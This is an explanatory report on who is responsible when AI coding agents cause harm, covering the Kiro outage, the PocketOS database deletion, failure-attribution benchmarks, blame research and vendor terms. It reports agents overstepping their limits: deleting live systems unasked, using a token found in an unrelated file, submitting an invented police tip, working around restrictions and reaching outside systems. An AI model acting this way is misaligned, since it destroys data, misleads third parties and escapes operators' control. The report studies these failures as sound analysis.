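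An investigator can ask the questions below, in order, about each choice that went wrong. This report put them together from the evidence on wording, clarification, permissions and review, and they are not an established test.

1. Did the text settle the choice? The text means everything the agent was working from at that moment, including the instruction file and the standing instructions.
2. If so, did the agent follow it? If it followed a clear but mistaken instruction, the author made the error. If it didn't follow the instruction, the model or the agent product failed.
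3. If the text left the choice open, was the agent's reading reasonable, given what it could see?
4. Could the agent have asked? That depends on whether anyone was available and whether its instructions encouraged questions.
5. Who granted the permission that gave the action effect?
6. What check was due before the action took effect, and did anyone make it?

An investigator who finds that the agent ignored a clear rule should still ask about permissions and checks, because they help explain why the wrong choice did damage.

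*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out faults in the evaluation and in the agent's working environment before blaming the agent. If the legal department's list of holds was a month out of date, an agent that followed it perfectly could still have erased the wrong record.

### The deletion program under three sets of facts

Suppose the agent took "inactive" to mean no login for two years, while the manager meant no purchase, so it erased customers who order by telephone and never log in. The instruction allowed either reading, and the agent's was reasonable if the customer table recorded logins but not purchases. It could still have asked the manager, who was at work, and a permanent deletion justified the interruption. But an administrator had let the agent erase live records, and the colleague who reviewed the query had only the manager's sentence to compare it with.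 The manager's wording and the agent's reading were both ordinary. The larger failing was the shop's, because it let the agent erase records on the basis of one sentence before anyone who knew the business had seen the list.

That judgement could have been different if the agent had opened a file that defined inactive customers as people who had stopped buying, because its reading would then have been unreasonable.

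Suppose the instruction file said never to erase a record under legal hold, and the agent could open the list of holds but erased a listed record anyway. The investigator should first check whether the rule was still in the agent's working text, because compaction can remove instructions, as it apparently did with Summer Yue's instruction to wait. If the rule was there, the manager's vague wording doesn't explain the loss. The vendor should then explain why the agent broke a clear rule, and the shop should explain why it relied on that rule alone to protect evidence in a lawsuit.

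An unchanged prompt can also start causing errors when the model is replaced. Suppose the shop has used the same instruction every month for a year, and the agent has always moved the records to an archive. The shop then switches to a newer model, which erases them. If repeated runs on a copy of the database show that the old model always archives the records and the new one usually erases them, the update very probably contributed to the loss. But the word "delete" had been ambiguous all year, and the old model's default happened to be what the shop wanted.

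Responsibility then depends on who changed the model and what warning they gave. A shop that upgraded the model itself should have rerun its tests. But if the vendor changed the model without changing its name, the shop had no reason to test that day, and the vendor would bear more of the responsibility.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a customer-facing service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers hadn't needed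 a second person's approval, which the company normally required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action.

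The two accounts mostly agree that the engineer's access was too broad, but they disagree about whether Kiro's choice matters. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Anyone with the engineer's role had permission to delete the environment, but an ordinary tool does so when somebody tells it to. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to delete it, and Amazon's statement doesn't explain who or what made that choice.

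In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes this as a gap between levels. People authorise tasks, agents choose the operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. On this view, Amazon's engineers had authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody had authorised it to decide that deleting a live environment was the right repair.

Neither Amazon's statement nor The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report gives the engineer's instruction or establishes whether Kiro requested authorisation before deleting the environment. If it did and the engineer agreed, someone carried out the check badly. If someone had switched off the authorisation request, an investigator would want to know who and why.

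"User error" is also imprecise. If an administrator created the overly broad role, then the administrator, not the engineer using Kiro, misconfigured it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and, according to The Decoder, trained its staff. These organisational changes suggest that the error wasn't only the engineer's. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

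The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon said the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident was internal. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Amazon's review of the December outage is internal.

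### PocketOS and its two suppliers

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026, a date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is separate from the live system and used for testing. When some credentials didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds.

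Railway gave its own account in a post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Point | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | PocketOS created it to manage web domains, and nothing warned that it could delete volumes | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious |
| The deletion | One command, with no confirmation | The command worked as it did for any script, but lacked the dashboard's 48-hour period for undoing it |
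| The backups | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
| The data | The latest usable copy was three months old | Railway recovered all of it |

The accounts disagree about the data mostly because they date from different times. Crane wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. By then PocketOS had restored the old copy and was rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people were arriving to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of their bookings.

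Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway tokens can be limited. Crane wrote that nobody could limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but none limited to particular actions, apart from a sign-in route for outside apps. So a narrower token for managing live domains might still have been able to delete the live volume.

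Crane also blames Cursor, quoting its documentation on guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that could destroy live systems. The deletion was that kind of command. But "can stop" is not a guarantee that the guardrails will catch every case, and Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Without knowing this, an investigator can't tell whether Cursor's check failed or PocketOS had turned it off.

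When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. One rule it quoted forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git manages versions of code, and the agent had sent its command to a cloud provider, so the rule didn't literally cover the deletion, although its purpose plainly did. Another rule was never to guess, and the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A confession like this is weak evidence, but the session log could show whether the agent had checked which environment used the volume.

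Even without a rule against it, the deletion was unreasonable. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it should have asked PocketOS about the credentials instead of searching unrelated files for a token. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own outside Railway. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted its backups, though Crane says the warning was hard to find.

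Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions sent by command and delayed the deletion of backups. It has also promised to make each token's access clearer. The delay would have helped regardless of why the agent deleted the volume.

### A vendor testing its own model

When a vendor operates its own agent, it cannot attribute the agent's errors to a customer. On 18 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting tips about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a message claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

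Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the test's rules told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". No rule barred it from submitting a form. "Destructive" is as open to interpretation as "inactive". An invented sighting could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, so it was unreasonable to treat the tip as harmless, even if it destroys nothing on a narrow reading of the rule.

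The task probably contributed too. Anthropic said the model "appears to have only been producing example content", which was close to what the test asked for. The test ran automatically at about 11:30 at night, so the model may have had nobody to ask. Anthropic had given the model live internet access, and apparently nobody checked the form before it went out.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes most of the behaviour it describes to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip fits that description poorly, because no restriction seems to have blocked the model. Novaknown describes a related test in which Claude was supposed to fill out forms and stop before the final step. It submitted several because it expected another confirmation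 page. In that test the instruction did determine what Claude should do, but Claude misjudged how the website worked.

As the vendor, Anthropic said it would change the model's training. As the operator, it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic added that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic safeguards.

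Combining the two roles also meant that no outside customer was monitoring the model. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", but they could not demand an explanation until Anthropic told them what had happened.

### Why "human error or AI error" is often a false choice

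A cause is necessary if the harm would not have happened without it, and a single harm can have several necessary causes. PocketOS would have kept its database running that Friday if the agent had asked about the credentials, if the token had not been in a file the agent could read, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. All of the outage depended on the agent's mistake, and all of it also depended on the stored token, so the percentages of a harm that depend on each cause don't have to add up to 100%.

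*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Both the misconfiguration and the models' own actions contributed to the unauthorised access, and the false information matters when judging whether a model's conduct was reasonable.

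A necessary cause isn't always blameworthy. The PocketOS deletion also required somebody to start the staging task, which was an ordinary thing to do. Blame depends on who fell short of what others could fairly expect, and courts have their own rules for deciding that.

Testing causes one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the agent erased the suing customer's record, and a faulty clean-up script would have erased it an hour later anyway. Correcting only one of them would not have saved the record, so testing each separately would seem to clear both. The investigator has to consider them together.

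If the manager typed "two months" instead of "two years" and the agent did exactly as it was told, "human error" describes the mistake reasonably well, although a check might have caught it. In a case like PocketOS, blaming only the human or only the AI would leave out something else that had to go wrong for the harm to occur. It could also lead people to fix the wrong thing, because the easiest cause to remove may not be the most blameworthy. Railway could add a delay within days, but nobody can retrain a model that quickly or be sure that retraining has worked.

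### Whether software can find the faulty step

Investigating every failure by hand would be slow, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 163 real changes to existing software. They ran three coding agents with six models, twice on each task, and 31.5% of the runs succeeded. For each failure, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for the earliest stage at which the agent had gone wrong.

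Requirements were the most common source of failure. Requirements failures accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the agent and model, compared with 5.5% to 17.8% for planning failures and 7.4% to 37.4% for coding failures. Requirements and planning together accounted for about two-thirds of failures. The software around the model also seemed to matter. Claude Code and Codex each solved about 40% of tasks with the same DeepSeek model, but requirements failures accounted for 40.5% of Claude Code's runs and 26.4% of Codex's.

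In one task, a user complained that importing tab-separated files removed spaces at the start and end of values, even when trimming was switched off. The request didn't specify that comma-separated files should behave as before. An agent that changed both would have failed on requirements, but the person who wrote the request might share the blame. The researchers inferred such requirements partly from the developers' finished code, which the agents couldn't see, and the agents couldn't ask for clarification. A requirements failure therefore doesn't prove that the agent interpreted the request unreasonably.

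Counting only the earliest mistake also hides later ones. If an agent misunderstands the request and then writes faulty code, the case counts as a requirements failure. If the same rule were applied to a whole organisation, reviewers would rarely be blamed, because they act after somebody else has made a mistake. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) records more of the later failures. It gave each of the 263 failures it reviewed a primary label for the earliest mistake that explained the outcome, and added secondary labels for any separate problems, such as an agent carrying forward a failure it already knew about.

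*LoLBench* (2026), which tests agents on long jobs in large software systems, divides blame for failures into fractions. Among problems in the requirements phase, misjudging the scope of the job was the largest or joint-largest for 27 of 28 agents. Fractions make it easier to compare many failures, but when two causes were each necessary, any division of blame between them is partly a convention.

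Finding the exact step where an error occurred is harder than identifying the stage. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting the step where it occurred and letting the work continue from there would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the usual convention is to count the earliest.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find that step in logs of several agents working together. The benchmark, Who&When, includes short logs averaging nine steps and long ones averaging 29. The table shows how often each model named the right agent and the right step.

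| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Even the best model named the wrong step in most of the long logs. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 long logs, so the two Opus models differ by a single log. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, which may do better.

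GPT-5.6 Sol did much better as the judge in SWE-RPG, where it agreed with people on 46 of 50 failures. But there it chose among four broad categories and had reference answers showing the correct requirements and plan. An investigator at the shop would have no such answers and might still be trying to find out what the manager had wanted.

Zheng and colleagues also found signs that models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of seven small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short logs, while the model itself named it in 14% with the best prompt. A second method strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the mistake and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30%. The classifier was trained on labelled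 examples, so it may partly have learned patterns particular to the benchmark. The shop couldn't use either method on a commercial model without access to its internal workings, though the vendor could.

These tools look for mistakes in an agent's work, but they don't establish who gave the agent its access or whether a reviewer should have stopped it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the fault sometimes lies outside the agent, for example when it faithfully carries out a plan based on outdated information. It recommends recording a model's proposed explanation separately from the one a person signs, and warns that combining several models' opinions doesn't make the result reliable.

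At the shop, a model might flag the agent's choice of logins over purchases as the possible start of the error. The investigator could then correct that choice on a copy of the database, let the agent continue, and check whether the telephone customers' records survived.

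## Who gets blamed inside organisations

The shop's managers may settle on someone to blame well before a careful investigation ends. The developer who approved the query is the easiest person to find, because their name is on the pull request. The pull request doesn't show who gave the agent access to live records, or who decided that reviewers should get through 40 changes a day.

### The moral crumple zone

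In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. This person is usually the nearest operator, who had only limited control over what the system did.

Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became very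 low and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects to accounts that stop there. The automation did most of the flying, which left pilots little practice at flying manually, and then handed control back at the hardest moment. She found a similar pattern at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators relied on the light and took much of the blame.

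A developer who approves an agent's change is usually better placed than those pilots, because the developer can read the code before it runs, ask a colleague about it, and reject it. If the shop's reviewer had the list of legal holds and half an hour to spare, but approved the query without reading it, the reviewer deserves some of the blame.

The comparison with the pilots becomes closer as the organisation removes those advantages. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by the technology executive Tony Bader, describes people who still approve every decision but have less control over how the choice is framed, because the AI has already ranked the options and set the default. The shop's reviewer sees a finished query that checks logins, with no sign that the agent could have checked purchases. That reviewer fits Elish's description well, having three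 minutes for each change and only the manager's sentence to go on. Amazon's "user error" statement about the Kiro outage may be another example, if the engineer who used the overly broad role had no part in creating it.

Whether the developer is a scapegoat depends mostly on the workload and information that someone else gave them, so their approval alone doesn't settle the question.

### What managers expect

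Surveys suggest that many organisations haven't decided who would answer for a failure. In an October study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, managers said it was unclear who should bear responsibility when increasingly autonomous AI systems go wrong (Bramwell, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work*, 2026). The study appears to be Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*, which for the first time compared leaders' views with those of entry-level and mid-level employees.

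Other surveys found similar disagreement. In *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong*, Gaetano (2026) reported answers gathered for the trade publication Accounting Today in July, which included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) reports that IBM research found UK businesses split on where responsibility lies.

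Answers like these show what people expect or think fair, not whom an organisation punished after a real failure. The disagreement still matters in practice, because a company that hasn't decided in advance who must explain a failure will decide afterwards, when the people with the most influence over the choice may also have something to hide.

Survey wording can also obscure who is supposed to be accountable. In an executive survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, 69% of respondents agreed that companies would have to manage differently to hold AI agents accountable for the agents' decisions and actions. On Bovens's definition, nobody can hold an agent accountable, because it can't face consequences. Executives who agreed might have wanted better rules for the people who run agents, or thought that the agent itself could take the blame.

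### Workers who defend an AI system's decisions

Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US workers subject to an arrangement of this kind. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post summarising the study, reports that six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. All had regularly used an AI decision-support system for at least three months. The researchers spent about an hour and a half with each of them at their workplace, and found three roles that the AI could have.

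When the AI acts as an assistant, it advises a professional, such as a clinician, who makes the decision and is accountable for it. When it acts as a manager, it produces a schedule or an allocation that becomes the default. Workers can depart from it, but one said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". When it acts as an arbiter, the AI makes the decision itself, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker has to explain it to the customer. One finance worker said, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Another complained that the system left staff uninformed.

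Workers must still answer for a decision after some or all of the authority to make it has moved to the AI, a mismatch the researchers call an accountability-authority asymmetry. It was greatest when the AI acted as an arbiter. Workers in that situation wanted explanations they could pass on to customers, including what the customer could have done differently. They also wanted a way to report circumstances that the system didn't capture, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

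The study covered 16 people, chosen to provide contrasts, so it can't show how common the problem is. The roles also overlapped with the industries, so some of what the finance workers said may reflect their industry rather than their role. But a longer study had similar findings. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and wrote in July 2026 that organisations expected workers to defend AI decisions they hadn't made. SmarterArticles reports that when workers couldn't keep learning from the people they dealt with, the duty to explain the AI's answer tended to become pressure to accept it.

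None of the 16 worked in software. A developer who can edit or reject an agent's code has more authority than a loan officer who can only relay a refusal, so formally the agent is an assistant. But in a team that merges most changes within minutes, a developer who holds one back for a day may have to justify the delay. The agent's version has then become the default, much as the schedules did for the workers in management.

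### Experiments on blame

Interviews can't isolate the AI's own effect on blame. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate it through four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team paired one human with either an AI system or a second human. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, where 100 put all of it on the first human. Some imagined being that human, and others judged a stranger.

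| Mistake | Whom participants judged | Score when the partner was an AI | Score when the partner was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 1) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial information (experiment 2) | Another person | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | Another person | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay (experiment 3) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
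| Discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants gave the human 7 to 13 points more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another person. They did this even when they had to take the extra responsibility themselves, and the harm caused by the mistake made little difference. But they didn't always blame the human more than the AI. In the first experiment, they put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI, though less than they put on a human colleague.

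People also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, most people divided responsibility between two humans fairly evenly. When the team included an AI, their scores were roughly one and a half to two times as spread out, which fits the split among managers in the surveys.

Nyilasy and colleagues think autonomy explains the effect. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they look for a human who could have acted differently. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. That is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have adjusted the rating to justify the blame. The experiment also compared an AI with a human instead of varying the freedom of one AI. If the explanation is right, people should blame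 agents more as they gain autonomy, but these experiments didn't test that directly.

Participants had no slider for blaming anyone else, including the bank, the vendor and the manager who had set up the team, so the results can't show whether people would prefer to blame the organisation. The scenarios were also imaginary, so the answers didn't affect anyone's job.

An experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University looked at what happens when a company treats an AI as a member of staff. According to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, 1,261 managers and executives in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told one group that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, another that a colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had.

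Across all 813 reliable responses, the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance, but they were larger among managers whose companies already had "AI employees". In that subgroup, managers who reviewed Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who reviewed the unnamed tool's, and they shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI. One manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin made an error at their company, people asked why Kevin had made it.

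Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report the same study in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. They write that when managers thought of the AI as an employee, they found 18% fewer errors, assigned nine percentage points less accountability to individuals and assigned eight points more to the AI. They don't limit these figures to companies that already had AI employees, although Krass reports no significant difference overall. An effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke, particularly if the subgroup is small, and only 23% of the managers surveyed said their company listed AI agents on its organisation chart. It would be safer to treat the result as a reason for a second experiment.

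The bank experiments compared an AI with a human colleague, while Wiles compared an AI that had a name and a job with an AI tool that had neither. This difference may explain why one set of results found extra blame for humans and the other found less. People may blame a tool least, an "AI employee" somewhat more, and a human colleague most. A company that gives its agent a name might therefore make it easier for managers to avoid blame, even though the agent still has no way to answer for the error.

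Neither set of experiments varied how clear the instruction was, so they can't show whether people would blame the shop's manager more for writing "inactive" than for writing "no purchase for two years". The "ambiguity" in the bank experiments was about which team member had caused the mistake, not what somebody had asked for. A suitable experiment would keep the harm and the agent's action the same, vary only the wording, and let participants blame the author, the reviewer, the company, the vendor or the agent.

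### Whether each agent should have one named owner

If organisations are unsure whom to blame and people tend to blame the nearest human, choosing someone beforehand may seem sensible. Speakers at a symposium for technology executives called for clear ownership of decisions, according to TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions*. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG went further and advised organisations to "Name a human accountable for every decision."

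That advice accompanied 29 experts' responses to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 17% disagreed to some degree and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies to avoid responsibility: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes were low.

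The 72% who agreed rejected one way of avoiding responsibility, but the statement didn't address whether a single person should own each agent. The same article also advised organisations to govern the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that these two pieces of advice are in tension. A company can quickly write a name on a form, but working out how several teams and a vendor share responsibility is much harder, so it may do only the first.

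Critics worry about whom organisations will name as the owner of an AI system. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that calling a system autonomous draws attention away from the people who set its permissions and chose to deploy it. They add that such systems often depend on workers whose role is hard to see, such as junior operators on short contracts, and that the arrangement can expose these workers to liability. Naming one of them as the owner would make it easier for everyone else to avoid blame.

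Seniority doesn't guarantee control either. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for some part of their organisation's AI work, and few controlled the investment decisions that shape where agents run, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. Executives can influence a deployment without controlling its budget, but they will struggle to answer for poor logs or unsafe access if they can't pay to improve them.

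The threat of blame may also work less well as agents improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. As a rough illustration, suppose that checking a change costs a reviewer £10 of effort and always reveals a fault. If one change in 20 is faulty, a reviewer who cared only about their own costs would check if missing a fault would cost them more than £200. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the penalty would have to exceed £10,000. An organisation that relied on fear would have to threaten severe punishment for a mistake that almost anyone could make, so it would do better to set aside paid time for checking.

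Supporters and critics are partly talking about different things, because having to explain a failure isn't the same as being at fault for it. The shop could name the head of its data team as the agent's owner. After the deletion, the owner might explain that they had asked the administrator in March to remove the agent's power to erase records, and that a director had refused. The owner would have done their duty, and the director would then have to explain the refusal. This arrangement fails if the shop ends its inquiry once it has identified the owner.

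### When ownership is fair

Matthias links fair blame to control. Applying this link to an agent's owner suggests the following conditions, though none of the studies of blame tested them.

| What the owner needs | What this means in the shop | Who should answer if the owner lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the agent | The owner can disable its database account without asking anyone | Whoever can disable the account |
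| Access to its records | The owner can read the session logs, approvals and settings | Whoever controls the records |
| A say in its permissions | The owner can refuse to let it erase live records | Whoever granted the access or overruled the owner |
| Time for the job | The owner has hours set aside to check the agent's work | Whoever set the owner's workload |

A say in an agent's permissions is more useful to an owner than the power to stop the agent, because the owner can influence permissions before anything goes wrong. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an owner with a stop button would probably have reached it too late. Summer Yue had longer, but her typed orders didn't stop the agent.

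An owner also has to be able to use these powers without being penalised. In Wiles's experiment, 98% of one group asked for a second review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly. If the shop's director complains each time the data team pauses the agent, the owner will probably pause it less often, and the director should share the blame for what the agent does while it is left running.

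## What contracts and the law say

Naming an owner settles who in the shop must explain an agent's mistake, but not who pays for it. The shop may want the vendor to cover part of its loss, and the customer whose record disappeared may want compensation from either company. The vendor's terms govern most of what the shop can claim. The customer never agreed to those terms, so their claim depends on the general law.

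### Users own the output and answer for it

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and recorded how each dealt with ownership, responsibility, customers' data and delegated work. The vendors mostly let users own the tool's output, and they make users responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users ownership of the output and require them to evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

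The user remains just as responsible when the agent does more on its own. Anthropic's consumer terms apply to text and to "Actions", which include changes to software and interactions with other systems, and the user accepts the risk of all of them. Treude objects that such terms treat delegation as ordinary use. They made sense when a developer accepted or rejected one suggested line at a time, but an agent may plan and carry out many steps before anyone checks them. Treude suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, making the change and releasing it.

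The findings are preliminary and cover published terms, which a large customer may be able to renegotiate. Treude also points out that developers may see the terms only when they open an account, so the person with a duty to check the output may not know about that duty.

Because the terms cover output in general, they don't distinguish between kinds of error. The user is responsible both when an agent reasonably misreads "inactive" and when it ignores a clear rule about legal holds. An investigator at the shop would treat the two cases very differently, but that would make little difference to a claim under terms like these.

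### Cursor's two clauses and GitHub's two kinds of customer

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's August 2026 terms makes the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions and for "bearing all risks" of using them. Clause 1.7 sets a stricter rule for an optional feature that runs suggested code without anyone reviewing it. A user who switches this on accepts the risk of outages, defects, data loss and security holes, and must also make sure that safeguards, testing and monitoring are in place.

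Neither clause mentions Cursor's product that approves pull requests. Approving a change isn't the same as running it, so clause 1.7 probably doesn't apply. Farrag and Saber think that on an ordinary reading of clause 1.4, the user stays responsible for evaluating a suggestion even after handing the evaluation to Cursor's own software. The shop could therefore rely on Cursor's judgement that the deletion program was low-risk and still bear the loss if that judgement was wrong.

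GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate output before they use it. Farrag and Saber found no similar duty in three documents that apply to enterprise customers with volume licences. One of those documents, which replaced GitHub's earlier enterprise terms in March 2026, makes the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent" that the customer creates. That describes an agent the customer has built, whereas Copilot is GitHub's product.

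Enterprise customers may still have a duty to check output. Duties can come from the general law whether or not a contract mentions them, and Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve every document that GitHub's agreement refers to. GitHub may spell out duties for individuals because consumer law expects clear warnings, and leave businesses to ordinary commercial law, but Anthropic states a duty to check in both its consumer and its commercial terms. Sourcegraph, another maker of coding tools, also makes business customers "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use". Its document has only 647 words, while GitHub's comparable document has 951 words and doesn't include such a sentence.

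Customers can also have trouble finding the terms that apply to them. Farrag and Saber found that a current GitHub document sent Copilot's business users to product terms that GitHub had marked as deprecated since 5 March.

### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap limits how much a vendor will pay, however much the customer has lost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Treude gives examples of both.

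| Vendor | Term | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer terms | Total liability is at most the amount paid or $100, whichever is greater | Vendor |
| OpenAI, enterprise customers | OpenAI covers certain claims about output, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features | Customer |
| Replit | The user covers Replit's losses from the user's use of the platform | Vendor |
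| Cursor | The user covers claims arising from unauthorised use, broken laws or submitted content | Vendor |
| JetBrains | The user covers claims about the user's inputs and outputs | Vendor |

Suppose a freelancer has paid Anthropic $240 in the period that counts towards the cap, and Claude deletes work worth $10,000. Under the consumer terms, the freelancer could recover at most $240, even if the deletion was plainly the model's mistake. A court might refuse to enforce such a limit, particularly against a consumer, but few people would bring such a case.

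OpenAI's indemnity would be little help to the shop. It covers claims that the output infringes intellectual property, so it might apply if an agent copied protected code, but not if it deleted the wrong customer's data. It also excludes beta services. The other indemnities in the table could make the shop's position worse. If a customer sued JetBrains over a program the shop built with JetBrains' assistant, JetBrains could ask the shop to pay.

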